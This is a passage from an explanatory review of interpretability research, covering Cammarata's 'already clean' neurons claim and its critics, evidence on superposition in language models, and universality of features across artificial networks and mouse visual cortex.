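as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises using many items at once, with λ setting the balance. Gorton, whose autoencoders found the missing curve features in InceptionV1 in 2024, also managed to split some of its polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

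The formula does not measure whether the network uses the directions. An autoencoder can find tidy features in a transformer whose weights are still random, so a good score does not show that the features reflect something the network learned. Gorton's curve features could also arise without the layer having to pack many features into too little space. If the layer represents orientation as a continuous quantity, as Fel and colleagues found, a curve halfway between two detectors excites both, and an autoencoder may record that mixture as a separate feature.

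### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. In it he withdrew *Zoom In*'s reading of the cat and car examples. He now thinks that networks rarely group things arbitrarily, and that poor tools and old network designs hid the reasons for the grouping.

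In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) reports a new interpretation of 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the spreading jets of a fireboat activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels push its sum below zero, but the ReLU keeps this from showing in the output. The whiskers and fur came from the visualization method, which searches for the highest activation by any route and tends to add animal details because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's group constrained the search to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also examined what suppresses it most.

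The original denial of any shared feature was never very secure, because it rested on feature visualization, which Geirhos and colleagues have since shown to be unreliable. The new reading partly relies on a retuned version of the same method, and adjusting the settings until a picture makes sense will probably produce such a picture even if the reading is wrong. The suppressing images are better evidence. Wheels are parts of cars, so suppression by wheels would be surprising in a car detector but expected in a V detector. Cats' legs fit the V less obviously than fox faces do. Plain drawings of Vs and circles, like those used on the curve detectors, would be a good test of the two readings, since they contain neither fur nor shiny metal.

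The interpretation of the supposed dog neurons has changed more. According to 高, AI agents traced the circuit, cut connections in it, and found that these neurons respond to any symmetrical object that directly faces the camera. They had looked like dog detectors because the training photographs include far more dogs than cars, which biases the visualizations towards dogs. A car seen from the front is therefore a true example of what they detect, and their signal passes to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

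Cammarata's stronger argument is that no later neuron reads the combination back out. Any useful feature has large weights to several neurons in the next layer, so spreading alone doesn't prove that the car feature is being stored. In the example with three directions, storage works only because something multiplies h by v₁ to get the first feature back. Without a similar step, the car feature isn't stored, and the circuit is ordinary composition, in which "car" and "facing forwards" contribute to whatever comes next. "Zoom In" also showed only this one circuit of its kind. Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example, so the evidence is thin for an idea that directed so much of the field's work.

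### Retraining the network

Correcting the two examples would still leave the rest of InceptionV1's late layers unexplained, and these had looked hopeless to interpret. Cammarata recalls finding almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He then updated the architecture while keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in the new networks are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

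高 reports the most direct test of superposition, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no route around this layer, so everything had to pass through those ten neurons. If a shortage of neurons makes networks pack unrelated features together, it should have done so here, but all ten neurons were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten detectors for different orientations, and two others covered round shapes.

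This result is striking, but it may not test the hypothesis in its strongest case. The toy models packed features together only when the features were rare. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, and for such common features the toy models also predict that a network short of neurons will represent fewer features instead of packing them together. Narrowing a late layer in the same way, where a neuron might represent one breed of dog, would be a harder test.

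Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and during training comes to respond to others, each related to the one before. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 高's example from vision, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Somebody who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

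A person can connect almost any two things in four or five steps, so the idea is meaningful only if researchers watch the steps happen. Cammarata says the steps hold up wherever he has followed neurons through training. He retrained the original InceptionV1 design, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and saw them take on neighbouring meanings. But a weight leading out of the broccoli neuron is still ambiguous, because knowing how the meanings came together makes the 25 connections easier to think about but doesn't reduce them to one.

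### Does it hold for language models?

Even if InceptionV1 has no superposition, that doesn't settle whether language models do, because they have a different design, different data and far more information to store. The evidence on language models is newer, and most of it comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in networks turning out to be tractable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks.

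A neuron in a modern language model multiplies two sums. One passes through a gate, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the other can be positive or negative, so the neuron has two "poles" that may do different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on how broadly one defines a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to have unrelated jobs too, until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

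In 2023, an earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. A neuron counted if a short explanation could account for more than half the variation in its activations, and only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons qualified, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes. Counting a neuron's main functions is more lenient, so only part of the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent is progress.

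The companion paper of November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then sorted the remaining strong activations by the circuits that produced and used them. Most neurons had a single function, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others.

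AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, in the range where it fires strongly.
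- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison is with random text and a description that gave only the general topic would often pass. The simulation is a much harder test, since it has to get the strength right for each token, and 73 per cent is a good score for a few lines of prose. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. This is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

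The sparsity figures so far all come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so somebody who could read every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 would still have to put that many together for each token. The number also rises in the three other dense families (those without a router). Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, the Qwen model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has only one job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

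Support has also come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the evangelist John. In both cases it adds the word "John", so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what makes it fire. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This measure would not catch a neuron that does unrelated jobs in different contexts.

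Even if their neurons are readable, language models could still use superposition in the residual stream, a running signal carried from layer to layer. InceptionV1 has nothing like it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, both sides have been describing real things in different parts of the model. Others continue to build on the older picture. For example, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) recommends sparse coding, the principle behind sparse autoencoders, for disentangling features.

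### How much changes

Some readers saw Cammarata's essay as a historic moment in science. Established researchers were less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

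Potts's complaint applies better to the October essay than to the companion paper, which appeared three weeks after the article. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because someone can know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still have very little idea how a few hundred thousand of them together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

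The text on which researchers measure neurons raises another doubt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that people originally wanted interpretability because models behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. A description can predict a neuron very well on ordinary text but be wrong about the rare prompt that leads to harm. Ignoring the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations carries a similar risk, because an average rise in loss of 2.9 per cent could hide a large change in a few cases.

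## Universality: do different networks learn the same things?

The third claim in "Zoom In" is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If each network instead learned something different, a description of every neuron in one Qwen model would be of little use for the next model. Olah and colleagues had less support for this claim than for their other two, and they called their evidence anecdotal.

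### The same detectors in four networks

The least controversial evidence comes from the first layer, where networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters. These filters respond to small patches of stripes at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues argue that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be natural for the same features and connections to recur across networks. They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

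Earlier researchers had shown that separately trained networks can develop highly correlated neurons, an effect called convergent learning. Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects fur texture and another has a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies. Most dogs in photographs are furry, so the two neurons would fire together on most pictures, although only the first would fire for a fur coat. Someone who believes that networks detect only textures could accept the correlation and remain sceptical.

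"Zoom In" therefore calls for stricter evidence. Researchers would characterise several features in detail and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then find corresponding features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Circuits thread, offers some evidence for universality. It identifies the detectors as single neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In each network, they form a family covering all orientations. The article also examines the weights leading into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, using a method that summarises many weights as a few groups of neurons, each with its own spatial pattern. In all three networks, one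 group responds to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, and where one excites the detector the other inhibits it. The article extracts only the two strongest groups, so finding two in each network is little evidence of universality, but the method did not force the groups to respond to these particular features.

This match covers circuits as well as features, but only for one family of simple detectors and one step of the computation. The article offers only a few "candidate" detectors for AlexNet trained on Places365. In 2025, researchers found a curve circuit in a vision transformer, which further supports universality because transformers have a very different design, but that circuit is also part of early vision.

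### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues write that circuits research could survive without universality but would take a different form. If the claim were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up what they found in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

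The comparison with cell biology also depends on universality. Biologists can study cells in general because the cells of different species have much in common. If every species had its own organelles and proteins, biologists might study only a few important species.

The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between networks and others don't. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) made this more precise by distinguishing strong universality from weak. Strong universality means the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means the models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

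### One algorithm, different parts

To test the two versions, Chughtai and colleagues needed a task whose possible features they could list in advance. They chose composing group elements. A group is a set of operations that can be carried out one after another, such as the rotations of a polygon or the reorderings of five objects. A small network received two operations, a and b, and had to output the single operation c with the same effect as both together.

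The algorithm they found in the networks has three steps. The network converts a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b). It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab). It then scores every possible answer c by

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the correct answer, because c⁻¹ then exactly undoes ab and leaves the identity matrix. Every finite group has a fixed list of basic ways to convert its elements into matrices, called irreducible representations. These are the features in the experiment, and a network can use one or several of them.

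Addition on a clock face is the simplest case. On a clock with n hours, the matrix for a can be a rotation by k × a/n of a full turn, where the whole number k identifies the representation. The score then becomes 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2, and the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
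| Score with k = 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

A network with k = 1 and a network with k = 2 both reach the right answer by the same method, but they compute different intermediate quantities. A network that uses both values of k separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

The main experiment used the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss by 70 per cent, so the remainder was mostly noise. The product ρ(ab) accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in most of the hidden neurons. But removing the more important of its two components raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.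 This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network relied on the product.

They then trained the same network from 50 random seeds, each giving different starting weights. Most of the networks learned two representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied. One representation never appeared. The networks often learned one representation instead of a similar one that would have performed better with weights of the same overall size. The researchers also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of these networks used the algorithm but with different representations. They regard this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

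Group composition may exaggerate the role of chance in which features a network learns. In the clock example, the scores for k = 2 are the scores for k = 1 in a different order, so neither has an advantage. Photographs have less of this symmetry, so a network trained on them may have fewer equally good options. The result still rules out strong universality as a general law. But as Chughtai and colleagues point out, a periodic table of features remains possible, because every network's features came from the same known list.

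### Neurons that recur in language models

Induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern, are among the best-known candidates for universality in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites them as an example of components that do the same specialised job in different models, and examines whether individual neurons also recur across models.

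The researchers used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Models this similar should be more likely to learn the same neurons, so the result gives a rough upper limit for models that differ more. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the models, compared each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, and kept its highest correlation in each. With so many neurons, some will match fairly well by chance. As a baseline, the researchers took the highest correlation after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which replaces its neurons with arbitrary directions. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

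In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) passed, compared with 4.16 per cent in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. The neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret. Many fired for one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others responded to position in the text, or to places in Canada or Japan.

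The models had more in common in how their neurons affect the output. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that make a related set of words more likely become common after about the halfway point. Near the end, neurons that make such sets less likely largely replace them. The models therefore arrange these roles similarly even though few of their neurons match one to one, which again looks like weak universality.

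Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour. Both this and Goodfire's later finding that most neurons in a Qwen model have one main function can be true, though they seem to conflict. Two models could each have readable neurons but divide concepts among them differently, with a neuron for ships in one and a neuron for sea voyages in the other. The correlations also include weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to be mostly dispensable, so neurons with the same main function could fall below the threshold. Counting only strong activations would show how much this affects the percentage.

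Researchers could compare sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, which would allow for features spread over several neurons. But an autoencoder's training also starts from random values, so two autoencoders may find different features in the same model. Researchers need to know how much two autoencoders trained on the same model agree before they can interpret disagreement between two models.

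*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five models. They appear early and steadily increase in number, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent of them remain universal at later stages. Removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse. This is partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) looked at larger structures by mapping how a model's attention heads respond to different kinds of token. The maps had much the same overall shape for four random seeds, including a "fin" formed by spacing characters, although the paper studied only the first seed closely.

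### Similar representations, different answers

Many studies of universality compare whole layers instead of looking for matching parts. They show the same inputs to two networks and record the activations in two tables, R and R′, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A popular measure, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), is

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where each column has an average of zero and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores rotations. Suppose one network has a neuron for curves, with activation x, and a neuron for fur, with activation y, and that x and y vary independently and by the same amount. Another network has two neurons with activations (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. CKA is exactly 1, although neither neuron in the second network is a curve detector.

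The second network contains the curve feature as a direction, because adding its two neurons gives a multiple of x. So here the features match by the essay's definition, and only the neurons differ. But real scores are below 1, and a whole layer's score can be high even when a rarely active feature is missing. The score also can't show whether the two networks compute and use the feature in the same way, as matching circuits would require.

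Gurnee and colleagues recount that earlier work on whole representations reached mixed conclusions. Some researchers found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights. Others found that networks learn the same subspaces but divide them differently among their neurons, or that parts of two networks can be joined with little loss of performance.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested a narrower claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). Jones and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) all converge on similar representations: "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Klabunde and colleagues compared representations using CKA and three other measures. On the full ImageNet data, all four showed that representations grow more alike as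 robustness increases. On two smaller datasets, they found no clear relation for ordinary images.

The networks' answers did not converge even on ImageNet, where more robust networks agreed with each other less often. By measures that compare whole layers, their representations were more similar on images where they disagreed than on images where they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. Retraining that layer brought the answers closer together. The networks had similar information but used it differently, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that they share circuits.

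*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest theoretical case for universality. It lists behaviours that recur across systems, including similar representations in different models, as one of five signs that such a theory is emerging. Simon and colleagues compare this to physics, where very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition. The theory they have in mind would predict coarse averages, as the theory of gases does without following each molecule. Its relation to mechanistic interpretability would be like that of physics to biology. Such a theory could explain why networks come to resemble each other without predicting which features any of them will have. Simon and colleagues also note that shared behaviour became more common as the field "converged on best practices", so networks may resemble each other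 partly because engineers now build them in similar ways.

### The prediction about brains

If different artificial networks learn the same features, brains might learn some of them too. Olah and colleagues noted that neuroscientists already believed animals have curve detectors. They wrote that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in brains would be much stronger evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

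Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, report something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they then used the network to generate 20 images that should all excite the neuron strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. This is close to feature visualization, except that the researchers could check the images against the real neuron. On average, the images produced 75 per cent of the response to the neuron's single best image, while the network had predicted 85 per cent.

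For many neurons, the images divided the field of view into two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Images that the researchers built this way produced 86 per cent of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31 per cent for images with texture throughout. In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did, much as high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth variation on the other.

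To test whether this helps detect object edges, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with stripes. In 99.1 per cent of cases, the image that most excited a neuron contained a boundary between bird and background. For 39.2 per cent of neurons, the two sides of that boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were. However, these tests ran on the artificial model of the neurons, not in live mice. In the model, the fineness of detail in either part was also only weakly correlated with a neuron's response to natural images.

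Ding and colleagues did not directly compare mouse neurons with high-low frequency detectors. They draw the parallel in their discussion, writing that the two-part structure "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. They went further in the abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this, which is reasonable given the differences. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine and smooth areas in general, but the mouse neurons depend on particular content, and their response fell to 55 per cent when the researchers replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs. The two projects were also not wholly independent, since the essay thanks Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, for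 discussing its links with neuroscience. The prediction has therefore partly succeeded, for a feature that resembles the one in the networks.

To tell whether the circuits match, researchers would need to know how the mouse neurons get their two-part structure. Ding and colleagues used a map of connections in the mouse cortex to show that neurons tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that feed them, as many models of vision assume. But they had only 19 input neurons to work with, too few to show how several inputs combine to produce the two parts. In artificial networks, researchers can read this directly from the weights.

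Researchers also disagree about how far the resemblance extends. Olah and colleagues were encouraged that units in artificial networks help to predict the responses of biological neurons, but a different computation can also produce good predictions, just as a fur detector can be mistaken for a dog detector. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization of Mouse Visual Cortex* (2019) compared the mouse's visual areas with the layers of VGG, an image network. The areas above the primary visual cortex seemed to work largely in parallel, not in sequence like VGG's layers. A mouse could therefore share some early features with an image network but use them in a differently organised system. No one has yet tested whether primates have neurons with the same two-part structure, and Ding and colleagues caution that the primary visual cortex is organised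 differently in mice and primates.
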